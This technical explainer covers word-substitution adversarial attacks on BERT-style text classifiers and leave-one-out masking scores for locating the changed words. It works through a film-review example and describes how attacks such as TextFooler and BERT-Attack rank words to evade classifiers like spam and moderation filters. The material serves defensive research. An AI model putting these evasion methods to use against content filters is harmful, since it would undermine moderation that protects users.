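# Finding the changed words in adversarial text by masking one word at a time

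## Adversarial text and the problem of finding the changed words

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative. An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier picks the wrong class, while its meaning to a human reader stays the same. These attacks now target neural networks, but the practice is older. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million attacks on English-language classifiers, traces it back nearly twenty years, to spammers who evaded spam filters. Google (2023) reported that spammers still try to get past Gmail's classifiers with look-alike characters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing.

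In a word-substitution attack, the attacker replaces a few words with others of similar meaning so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The text still reads more or less normally, and a spell-checker finds no errors. The defender sees only the altered text and the classifier's answer, never the original. One proposed way to find the replaced words is to mask each word in turn, run the classifier again, and measure how far its confidence falls.

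### What a text classifier returns

For each class, the classifier computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any number and means little by itself. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With two classes and logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first class is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)). Each additional class adds a term to the denominator. The classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The true label is the correct class, which is not available to the classifier once it is in use.

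*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives the logits for a film review before and after an attack. The original review calls the film "absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and a "sick joke". The classifier gives the negative class a logit of 3.44 and the positive class −3.46, so the probability of negative is 0.999. The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly". "The tough trash" is clumsy, but the review is still clearly negative, so its true label has not changed. The logits are now −1.85 for negative and 2.17 for positive, so the classifier predicts positive with a confidence of 0.98. The attack counts as a success because the predicted label now differs from the true one.

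Reading logits instead of probabilities matters because, near the ends of the scale, softmax turns large differences in logits into small differences in probability. In the same example, the two logits are 6.9 apart before the attack and about 4.0 apart after it, but the winning probabilities are almost the same, at 0.999 and 0.98.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial text by two conditions, F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε. Here F is the classifier, X is the original text, X′ is the altered text, Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The second condition is less reliable, because a program computes Sim and a human reader may disagree with the result. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The predicted label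 changed from negative to positive, but the meaning did too, so the new label is correct.

Attackers can also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences, but Zhu, Li and colleagues treat word replacement as the main practical threat in *RTD-Guard* (2026). They argue that spell-checkers often filter out typos, and that rewritten sentences succeed less often and tend to drift from the original meaning.

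### Sub-words and the mask token

Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim classifier. It is usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its close relatives, adapted to a particular classification task. Two features of BERT affect what a defender can do by hiding words.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Most common words are a single piece, but a rarer word breaks into several sub-words. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Hiding one word can therefore mean hiding two or three pieces. This is likely to happen in attacked texts, since an attacker may well pick an unusual synonym, and a misspelling will seldom have its own piece.

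To classify a text, BERT places a special marker in front of it and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for that marker using every piece of the text. A final layer multiplies this vector by one set of weights for each class, and the products are the logits. Each piece also has its own vector, which depends on all the other pieces. A word like "worst" may therefore count for a great deal in one sentence and very little in another, so one cannot subtract a fixed contribution for each word.

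The other feature is the mask token, a special symbol written [MASK] that stands for a hidden word. It comes from BERT's first stage of training, in which BERT is trained as a masked language model, meaning it learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides of them. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the pieces in each text at random and trained the model to predict them. They replaced a chosen piece with the mask token 80% of the time and with a random one 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. If "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", for example, the text can become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stay as it was. This stage needs no human labels, because the original text contains the right answers.

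A second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model as a classifier on labelled examples, which do not contain the mask token. Devlin and colleagues saw this mismatch as a drawback and mixed in the random and unchanged words to reduce it. A defender who masks words is therefore using a token that a BERT classifier has processed many times, but normally never while learning to tell good reviews from bad ones.

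A mask token has two uses that are easily confused. When a defender masks a word and runs the victim classifier, the classifier returns class scores for the text with the gap in it, but does not fill the gap. A masked language model does that, and a defender may or may not use one as a separate tool.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

Defences against adversarial text address three tasks. Detection determines whether the text as a whole is adversarial. Localisation identifies the words the attacker changed or inserted (the perturbed words). Repair produces a new text that the classifier labels correctly. For the film review, a detector would flag it as adversarial, a localisation method would pick out "tough" and "silly", and a repair method would put back "worst" and "sick", or use other words that also lead to the correct label.

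Detection alone leaves the operator with a suspicious text and no usable label for it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, call this the core limitation of earlier detectors and add a second component that corrects the text. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) gives two reasons why simply rejecting flagged texts may not be feasible. First, a detector can also flag clean texts (the share it flags is its false positive rate), so honest users lose messages. Second, an attacker can send adversarial inputs so that the rejections amount to a denial-of-service attack.

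Repairing the changed words is a separate task from finding them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, use one component to find perturbed words and another to restore them. They point out that deleting the suspected words would leave fractured sentences, on which language-processing models do worse. The second component does not have to recover the exact original word, because they assume that a word of similar meaning is enough for the classifier to get the label right. A repair that meets this standard may therefore not help someone who wants to know which word the attacker replaced.

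Masking tends to blur these distinctions because it produces a result for each task. Every word gets a score, which looks like localisation. The highest score, or the pattern of all the scores, can be used to judge whether the whole text is adversarial. And if masking a word changes the label, the new label is a candidate for the correct one. But evidence that masking works for one task does not show that it works for the others. For example, a detector may correctly flag a text because of a drop at a word the attacker did not change, and anyone using it to find the changed word would then look at the wrong one.

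### Who wants the location, and what they can see

Knowing which two words in a long post to look at helps a content moderator judge a doubtful case quickly. Many moderators rent their classifier. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation, such a customer gets back a flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI suggests using these for purposes such as logging and queues for human review, and advises against treating the scores as an automatic blocking decision. The customer cannot see the model's internals or its gradients, which describe how the output would respond to tiny changes in the input. Researchers call this black-box access, and it is enough for hiding words and comparing scores. If an attack has pushed a threatening post below the flagging threshold, though, the predicted class is in effect "harmless", so a fall in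 confidence in that class shows up as a rise in the score for threats.

The operator of a spam filter usually owns the model and so has white-box access, including to its logits and gradients. The operator can therefore mask words or use other methods, such as computing word importance directly from the gradients. Time is limited, however, because the filter has to process each message as it arrives. Locating the changed words would help show which words the filter relies on too heavily and which substitutions to add to its training data.

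An analyst examines the texts that got through afterwards, and so can work slowly. Asthana and colleagues argue that knowing how attackers work, including which parts of a text they manipulate, can help to uncover the people behind misinformation or abuse campaigns. They also set the task of identifying the attack program that produced a given text, which would interest an analyst. An analyst inside the company may have a full copy of the model, while one outside it may have no more access than the moderator has.

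None of these people has the original text or knows the true label in advance. Researchers have both because they ran the attacks themselves, so they can check whether a method picked out the right words.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. Jin and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, assume an attacker who cannot inspect the model but can send it texts and see its confidence each time. These scores let the attacker search for the few words that matter, as Li, Ma and colleagues did in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) suggests that ordinary users of a platform probably get less feedback and mostly learn only what gets flagged. With so little feedback, an attacker cannot tell precisely which words to change, and may well change more words or different ones. Laboratory attacks could therefore be a poor guide to the texts that moderators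 receive.

### The argument for masking

The argument that a large drop in confidence points to a changed word depends on five premises. Any of them can fail while the others hold, so the following sections test them separately.

1. The attacker changed few words. Mosca and colleagues state this as a property of attacks that preserve meaning: they replace as few words as possible. The attacker has good reason to, since every further replacement risks altering the sense or alerting a reader. Keyword stuffing, which Google lists among the tricks of real spammers, does not fit the premise at all.

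2. Those words now hold up the wrong decision. The original text got the right label and the altered text does not, so the replacements must have made the difference, as Mosca and colleagues reason. But a replacement does two things at once. It brings in "tough" and it takes away "worst". If the damage came mainly from the loss of "worst", then "tough" may be holding up very little, and hiding it will not bring "worst" back.

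3. Masking a word removes its influence and does nothing else. Zhu and colleagues rely on the first half of this when they mask suspicious words to disrupt their effect. The second half is harder to grant. The mask token is itself an input, one that was absent from fine-tuning, and the vectors of all the remaining words shift when a neighbour disappears. Some part of any drop may come from the gap.

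4. The drop is larger than for ordinary important words. This premise carries the most weight, because every text has words that matter to its label. In the unaltered review, "worst" is exactly the word that a good classifier ought to depend on. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, expect changed words to react more strongly than naturally important ones, though they measure how far the model's internal representation of the text moves, not how far its confidence falls. Their reason is that adversarial texts lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another and small changes have large effects. Zhu and colleagues agree, and add that clean texts stay stable when someone masks words at random. Important words are not random words, however. And Mosca and colleagues observe that classifiers often get adversarial texts wrong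 with high confidence, which sits awkwardly with the picture of a text balanced on the boundary.

5. Testing words one at a time is enough. With a single changed word this is trivially true. With two, hiding "tough" leaves "silly" in place, and "silly" may be able to keep the label positive without help. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe effective attacks as coordinated, with several replacements chosen to work together. If that is right, each changed word might look harmless when tested alone, and the wrong label would give way only when a defender hid several of them at once.

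## The leave-one-out score, defined and computed

Testing these premises requires an exact score. Let x be the text, y the class that the classifier predicts for it, and p(y | x) the classifier's confidence in that class. Let x₋ᵢ be the same text with word i masked and every other word kept. The leave-one-out score of word i is

s(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x₋ᵢ)

For example, if the confidence is 0.98 on the full text and 0.69 with the word masked, the word scores 0.29. Subtracting in this order makes the score positive when masking lowers the confidence, so the words that matter most to the prediction get the highest scores.

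### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the full text. Record the predicted class y, the confidence in y and, if the classifier provides them, the logits.
2. Split the text into words, and note which sub-words belong to each word.
3. Mask one word and leave the others as they are.
4. Run the classifier again and read its confidence in y, even if it now predicts a different class.
5. Subtract this confidence from the one recorded in step 1. The result is the word's score.
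6. Put the word back, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other word.
7. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest. This list is the word importance ranking.

A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong when hiding a word changes the prediction. Hiding "tough" in the attacked film review lowers the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, positive, from 0.98 to 0.03. The classifier now predicts negative with a confidence of 0.97, so comparing only the winning confidences, 0.98 and 0.97, would wrongly suggest that "tough" hardly matters.

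Step 6 matters because a word's score depends on the rest of the text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important word from a question without putting it back, scored the remaining words again, and repeated. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single removal. The scores from one text are therefore a poor guide to a version with more words missing.

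A word that BERT splits into several pieces should still get one score, and the simplest way to compute it is to mask the whole word at once. Li and colleagues' BERT-ATTACK replaces the word with a single mask token and matches the word to its pieces only later, when choosing a substitute. A defender could also use one mask token per piece, which keeps the number of tokens the same but reveals how many pieces the masked word had. Either method works if the defender uses it for every word.

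Scoring each piece separately and adding up the results gives a different quantity. Masking only "##less" in "flightless" leaves "flight" in place, and masking only "flight" leaves "##less", so neither run measures what the classifier does without the word. Tuck and Verma add up the scores of a word's pieces, but their scores come from gradients and attention, which the model produces for every piece without removing any. Adding up scores tends to give higher totals to words with many pieces. That may help a defender, since an attacker's unusual synonym is often such a word, but it also raises the scores of rare words that the original writer chose.

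### From erasure to leave-one-out

The score began as a way to explain neural networks. Early in 2016, *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* introduced an "omission score", which measures how much a network's internal representation of an image caption changes when one word is left out. When "baby" was left out of one caption, the network retrieved a picture of a grown man lying on a bed.

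Later that year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the effect on the model's decision instead. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, units inside the network, and whole words. They scored a word by the relative change, when it was erased, in the negative log-probability of the correct label, which is large when the model is badly wrong. (Their formula as printed would give helpful words a negative score, but their results use the opposite sign.) They applied this to three networks trained on film reviews. The word "worst" had an average score of 7.7 in the strongest network, 4.7 in the next and just under 1 in the weakest. A word's score therefore depends on the classifier, and a ranking made with one model may not hold for another.

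Feng and colleagues used the simpler difference in confidence given above, measured on the predicted label, as did Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, still uses the same formula to pick out the words behind a written report's classification.

Gradient saliency estimates the same fall without removing anything. Multiplying a word's vector by its gradient estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero, assuming the output changes at a constant rate. Removing a word is a large step, though, and the rate may well change along the way. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for every word, but only with white-box access. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes erasure, which measures the change in output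 directly, from gradients, which approximate it. The approximation can be good. Feng and colleagues found that it chose the same words as one-by-one removal, although they were looking for the least important words and a defender wants the most important. Attention weights are less closely related to the fall. They are the proportions in which a model such as BERT mixes information from different words while computing each word's vector, so they describe a step inside the computation rather than its effect on the answer. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) calls their validity as explanations controversial. Detectors use such measures mainly to choose which words to examine. Tuck and Verma try both gradients and attention, and *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses gradients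 to decide which words to mask.

### What the sign means

The score is positive if the word supported the predicted class and negative if it counted against that class, in which case masking the word raises the classifier's confidence in that class.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used negative scores to find words that mislead a model. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scores −0.90, which means that erasing it cut the negative log-probability of the correct label by 90%. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scores −0.83.

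Those scores use the correct label, which a defender does not know. When a classifier gets a text wrong, a word that misled it has a positive score on the predicted label, because the word supports the wrong answer. With two classes, this score is exactly the negative of the score on the correct label, since any probability that one class loses goes to the other. A defender therefore looks for large positive scores. But a word behind an ordinary mistake can score just as a planted word does. "Revelatory" was the reviewer's own word, and it misled the model without any attacker.

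A word can also get a negative score because of its usual tone rather than its meaning in the sentence. Wallace and colleagues added "terribly" before words such as "wonderful" in 66 positive examples, so that "terribly" only added emphasis. When they ranked the words from the most negative score upwards, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68, so it was usually first or second.

A score near zero means that the classifier's confidence barely changes when the word is removed, but a reader may still need that word. When Feng and colleagues removed "Broncos" from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence, although a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. Important words also stand out less sharply than one might hope. In film-review sentences averaging 20 words, Wallace and colleagues found that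 nearly six words per sentence each had more than 5% of the total importance. They suspect that confidence is too sensitive to the loss of unimportant words. If so, a defender will find several fairly high scores even in unaltered text.

### Probability, logit and WDR

The score defined above is a drop in probability. In BERT-ATTACK, Li and colleagues instead use a drop in logit, which is the logit of the correct label on the full text minus its logit with the word masked. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses the same formula. An attacker starts from a text that the classifier gets right, so the correct label is also the predicted label. A defender can therefore use the predicted label in the formula instead of the correct one.

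The two versions differ because probabilities saturate, as the film review's 0.999 and 0.98 illustrate. The margin, m, is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), a curve that flattens near 1. Its slope at confidence p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, about 0.02 at 0.98, and 0.001 at 0.999. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how language models suppress an answer, gives an example in which a rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but requires the logit to increase by 9.22. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that alter a model's internal values, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

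Saturation almost completely hides negative scores. If the classifier is 98% confident, no word can score below −0.02, however strongly it supports the other class. Scores computed from logits don't have this lower limit.

A single logit also has a weakness: its baseline is arbitrary, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If masking a word lowered the logits of all classes by the same amount, the score would be high even though the probabilities stayed the same.

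The Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR) of Mosca and colleagues avoids this by comparing two logits. Writing z for a logit and y for the class predicted on the full text,

WDR(i) = z(y | x₋ᵢ) − (the highest z(k | x₋ᵢ) among the other classes k)

This is the margin that remains after word i is replaced. Mosca and colleagues use a token for unknown words instead of the mask token. The WDR measures the margin itself, not how far it dropped from the full text's margin. It also runs in the opposite direction to the leave-one-out score, so a low WDR is suspicious. A negative WDR means the predicted label has changed. Mosca and colleagues pass the sorted WDR values to a trained detector, but the values can also be read directly.

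Within one text and with two classes, the drop in probability and the WDR always rank the words the same way, because the confidence after removal depends only on the margin after removal. This no longer holds when a defender compares words from different texts or applies one threshold to all texts. With more than two classes, the rankings can differ even within one text. For example, a WDR of 2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88 when the predicted class has a single serious rival, but 0.71 when it has three equally strong rivals.

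Someone who receives only probabilities can undo much of the saturation by converting each confidence p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin. *Forbidden Facts* proves that, for any number of classes, raising one logit by some amount while holding the rest fixed raises that class's log-odds by the same amount. Log-odds are also called "logits", but *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) cautions that they are not a network's raw logits.

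Kim and colleagues score words by the fall in base-2 log-odds. In their example, "It's also, clearly, great fun", blanking out the second comma lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.979 to 0.890, a drop of only 0.09. The odds fall from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, which gives a score of 2.5. Neither 0.09 nor 2.5 is a plausible measure of what a comma contributes, so changing the scale does not remove the effect of the gap left by the blanked-out word. The conversion also fails when a service rounds a confidence to 1.00, because the log-odds are then infinite.

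Probabilities have advantages too. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, reports differences in probability as well as logits, on the grounds that a quantity between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across inputs. For a defender, a drop from 0.98 to 0.03 is also easier to explain to a moderator than a margin of −3.64.

Some attackers add a bonus for words whose removal changes the label. Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old one's. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) uses the same rule with a mask token in attacks on classifiers for Indian languages. With two classes, the rise equals the fall, so the bonus doubles the score of every word that flips the label. The ranking of the words stays the same, because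 a word that flips the label already scores higher than one that does not.

### The film review, word by word

Mosca and colleagues give the logits for the film review with four different words removed, before and after the attack. The other columns below are calculated from these logits. The margin after removal is the WDR, which differs from their figures by 0.01 in places because of rounding.

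| Version and word removed | Negative logit | Positive logit | Margin of predicted class | Confidence in predicted class | Drop in probability | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (negative), none | 3.44 | −3.46 | 6.90 | 0.999 | | |
| worst | 1.68 | −1.75 | 3.43 | 0.969 | 0.03 | 1.76 |
| sick | 3.34 | −3.42 | 6.76 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| absolutely | 3.40 | −3.45 | 6.85 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
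| realized | 3.41 | −3.47 | 6.88 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Attacked (positive), none | −1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 | 0.982 | | |
| tough | 2.14 | −1.50 | −3.64 | 0.026 | 0.96 | 3.67 |
| silly | 1.38 | −1.37 | −2.75 | 0.060 | 0.92 | 3.54 |
| absolutely | −0.31 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.688 | 0.29 | 1.69 |
| realized | −1.07 | 1.36 | 2.43 | 0.919 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

On the full attacked review, the confidence in positive is exp(2.17) / (exp(2.17) + exp(−1.85)) = 8.76 / (8.76 + 0.16) = 0.982. Without "tough", it is exp(−1.50) / (exp(−1.50) + exp(2.14)) = 0.22 / (0.22 + 8.50) = 0.026. The leave-one-out score for "tough" is therefore 0.982 − 0.026 = 0.96. The drop in logit is 2.17 − (−1.50) = 3.67, and the WDR is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. For the untouched word "absolutely", the confidence after removal is exp(0.48) / (exp(0.48) + exp(−0.31)) = 1.62 / (1.62 + 0.73) = 0.69, which gives a score of 0.29.

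All three versions rank the two replaced words, "silly" and "tough", highest. Removing either one restores the correct label, whereas removing "worst" from the clean review leaves the classifier 97% confident that the review is negative. Testing one word at a time is enough in this case because the label stays positive only when both replaced words are present. Hiding "tough" works even without restoring "worst", because the rest of the review is negative enough for the classifier to recover.

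Untouched words can also score high. "Absolutely" scores 0.29 in the attacked review, nearly ten times as much as "worst" scores in the clean one, although "worst" is strongly negative and "absolutely" only adds emphasis. Most of that gap comes from saturation. Removing "worst" lowers the margin by 3.47 (from 6.90 to 3.43), and removing "absolutely" lowers it by 3.23 (from 4.02 to 0.79). The drops in the single logit are also close, at 1.76 and 1.69. A defender who flagged every word with a drop in probability above 0.2 would wrongly flag "absolutely". With logits, any threshold low enough to flag "absolutely" would also flag "worst".

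Saturation is only part of the explanation, though. Removing "absolutely" lowers the margin by only 0.05 in the clean review but by 3.23 after the attack, and the drop from removing "realized" grows from 0.02 to 1.59. The attacker changed neither word, so the attack has made the prediction more fragile in general. This helps with detecting an attack but makes the changed words harder to locate, because the unchanged words also score higher.

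The logits may help tell the two kinds of word apart. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage to a model will push its output towards an even split, and so reduce its confidence in a wrong answer it had favoured. The result for "absolutely" fits this pattern, with both logits moving towards zero. For "tough" and "silly", the logits swap places and the classifier becomes confident in the opposite class. General damage would not normally do that, unless the token that fills the gap itself pushes the output towards negative.

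The two halves of the table also show how the replacements work together. If the attack changed nothing in the rest of the review, which the table omits, then the clean review without "worst" and the attacked review without "tough" differ in only one word, "sick" or "silly". Their margins in favour of negative are 3.43 and 3.64, so with the first word hidden it hardly matters which of the two is present. With "tough" in place, however, removing "silly" moves the margin by 6.77, so "silly" has its effect almost entirely in combination with "tough". The scores therefore do not measure each word's share of the attack's effect. The drops in margin for the two words, 7.66 and 6.77, add up to 14.43, which is more than the 10.92 by which the attack moved the margin.

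This example is limited evidence for the method. It is a single review, and the table covers four of its words, so another untouched word might score higher than "absolutely" or even "silly". The clean review is also an easy case because "trash" and "a sick joke" keep the confidence high after "worst" is removed. A one-line review might have only one word that reveals the writer's opinion, and removing it could cause as large a drop as removing "tough" does here. Mosca and colleagues give this as a likely reason their detector does worse on a collection of short reviews.

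## How BERT-Attack and related attacks choose words

Attackers used the leave-one-out score before defenders did, and under easier conditions, because they have the original text and its correct label. The best-known attacks of this kind, which date from 2018 to 2020, score every word in a text that the classifier labels correctly, then replace words in order of importance until the predicted label changes.

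Ranking the words lets an attacker avoid searching every combination of substitutes. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that a text with W words and T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has about 7 × 10²⁰, far too many to try. An attacker who ranks the words and changes them in order tries at most T substitutes per word, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

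### DeepWordBug and PWWS

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells important words (for example, "Artist" becomes "Artsit"). Its Replace-1 score is a leave-one-out score that measures how far the classifier's prediction score falls when a word is replaced with the "unknown" token, which stands for any word outside the classifier's dictionary.

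Gao and colleagues also tried three scores suited to recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The temporal head score compares the prediction on the text up to and including a word with the prediction on the text before it. The temporal tail score compares the prediction on the text from that word onward with the prediction on the text after it. The third is a weighted sum of these two.

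The tests covered eight text datasets and allowed at most 30 character edits per text. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced a recurrent classifier's accuracy by an average of 7% of its original value. Choosing the words by Replace-1 score reduced it by 63%, by temporal tail score 68%, and by a gradient-based ranking only 16%. On a character-level classifier, Replace-1 did best, with a reduction of 49% compared with 11% for random choice.

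The type of attack partly explains these large gains. A word-based classifier treats nearly every misspelling as "unknown", so Replace-1 measures almost exactly the change the attack will make. This is not true of synonym attacks, because hiding "worst" does not have the same effect as replacing it with "tough".

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, deal with this by measuring both effects. Their attack, PWWS, replaces each word with the "unknown" token and records the fall in the true label's probability, which they call the word's saliency. It then tries every synonym of the word from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and records the biggest fall that any synonym causes, ΔP. The priority of word i is

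H(i) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where S is the list of saliencies for the whole text. The saliency has limited influence in this formula. The saliencies of two words can differ by at most 1, so softmax gives one word at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The values of ΔP can differ by far more than that.

Ren and colleagues compared three orders for replacing words, using the same rule for choosing synonyms each time. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, a recurrent classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 62.5% when the attack replaced words from the start of the text to the end. It fell to the same 62.5% in order of saliency, and to 53% in the PWWS order. Across six pairings of a collection with a classifier, saliency order beat text order three times, lost twice and tied once. Leave-one-out scores alone therefore helped this attack little, probably because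 a word can strongly affect the classifier's prediction and still have no synonym that changes the prediction much.

### TextFooler and BAE

TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) ranks words by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the true label's score falls. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would break the grammar. For each remaining word, it collects up to 50 synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a similarity model. If any of the remaining synonyms flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the true label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

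When deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the drop in the original label's score. With more than two classes, this extra term can change the order in which words are ranked. Suppose a news classifier gives "World" a probability of 0.91 and each of three other topics 0.03. Deleting word A lowers "World" to 0.30 and raises "Business" to 0.64. Deleting word B lowers "World" to 0.25 and spreads the rest almost evenly, with "Sports" just ahead at 0.27. Ranked by the drop alone, B comes first, at 0.66 against 0.61. With the extra term, A comes first, at 1.22 against 0.90. The term therefore gives more weight to words whose deletion shifts probability to one wrong label rather than spreading it across several.

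TextFooler's published code replaces the word with a marker for out-of-vocabulary words instead of deleting it. On GitHub, a user objected that BERT would split this marker into four pieces, which might affect the other words. The person who replied disagreed and reported that the difference was "not obvious" in a test of both methods.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, also delete each word and measure the fall in the correct label's probability, but without the extra term. To find substitutes, BAE replaces the word with a mask token and takes suggestions from a masked language model. These fit the surrounding sentence better than words from a synonym list, but they may change its meaning. For "the food was good", the model may suggest "bad" in place of "good", so BAE also needs a similarity model to filter out such suggestions.

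BAE can replace an important word or insert a new word beside it. When it attacked BERT on short film reviews, 24% of the reviews withstood replacement alone but not an attack that could either replace or insert words. An insertion removes nothing from the original text, so its whole effect comes from the added word.

### BERT-Attack's two stages

BERT-Attack first ranks the words and then replaces them. Li and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

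1. Replace each word in turn with the mask token, run the victim classifier, and record how far the true label's logit falls.
2. Sort the words by this fall and keep only a set percentage from the top of the list.
3. Give the whole text, with nothing masked, to a masked language model, and take its most probable words at each position as candidates.
4. Starting with the top-ranked word, try each candidate in its place. Stop if the label changes.
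5. If no candidate changes the label, keep the one that lowers the true label's logit the most, and go on to the next word in the list.

BERT may appear twice in this procedure, as the victim classifier in steps 1 and 2 and as a separate model that supplies substitute words in step 3. The victim can also be a different kind of model. Li and colleagues used BERT only for the substitutes when they attacked a recurrent classifier of film reviews, and they cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 10.2%. The ranking needs no language model, so a defender can use it without the rest of the attack.

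BERT-Attack uses the mask token only to rank words. Li and colleagues leave the text unmasked in step 3 because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model might just as well suggest "dog". Leaving the word in place keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning, and a single pass through the model produces suggestions for every position. The model still does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment classifiers the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

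When BERT splits a word into several pieces, the attack combines the suggestions for the separate pieces and ranks the combinations by how likely they are under the language model. Skipping these words made the attack weaker in Li and colleagues' tests, leaving the victim model with 7.1% accuracy on Yelp reviews instead of 5.1%.

The attack computes the ranking once, on the original text, but tests each new substitute with the earlier replacements already in place. A late replacement may therefore work only in combination with earlier ones, as "silly" did with "tough" in the film review above.

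The five attacks rank words as follows:

| Attack | What it does to the word | What it reads | What else affects the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (Replace-1) | Replaces it with the "unknown" token | Prediction score | Nothing |
| PWWS | Replaces it with the "unknown" token | True label's probability | Effect of the best synonym |
| TextFooler | Deletes it | True label's score | Rise in the new label's score if the label flips |
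| BAE | Deletes it | True label's probability | Nothing |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces it with the mask token | True label's logit | Nothing |

Researchers often run these attacks from toolkits, which do not always follow the papers. TextAttack, an open-source collection of attacks, runs BERT-Attack with its "unk" option, which inserts BERT's unknown-word token where the paper specifies [MASK]. OpenAttack, another collection, also uses the unknown-word token, but it uses probabilities instead of logits, adds TextFooler's extra term, and never scores the last word of a text. Its version of BAE inserts the unknown-word token after the word without removing the word, so the score measures the effect of adding a token, not of removing the word. Two studies reporting results for "BERT-Attack" may therefore have ranked words differently.

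The percentage in step 2 also varies. Li and colleagues set the limit at 40% of the words for most collections, according to correspondence that TextAttack's developers quote in their code. They add that the limit hardly matters, since most attacks need only a few changes, and that it is meant to save effort on very hard texts. OpenAttack stops at about 20%.

### How much the ranking helps

Li and colleagues tested their ranking on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. BERT's accuracy before the attack was 85.1%.

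| Order of attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

The ranking made the attack more successful with fewer words changed. But starting with the least important words still overturned about two-thirds of BERT's correct answers, so an attacker can evidently often succeed by changing words that score low on the original text.

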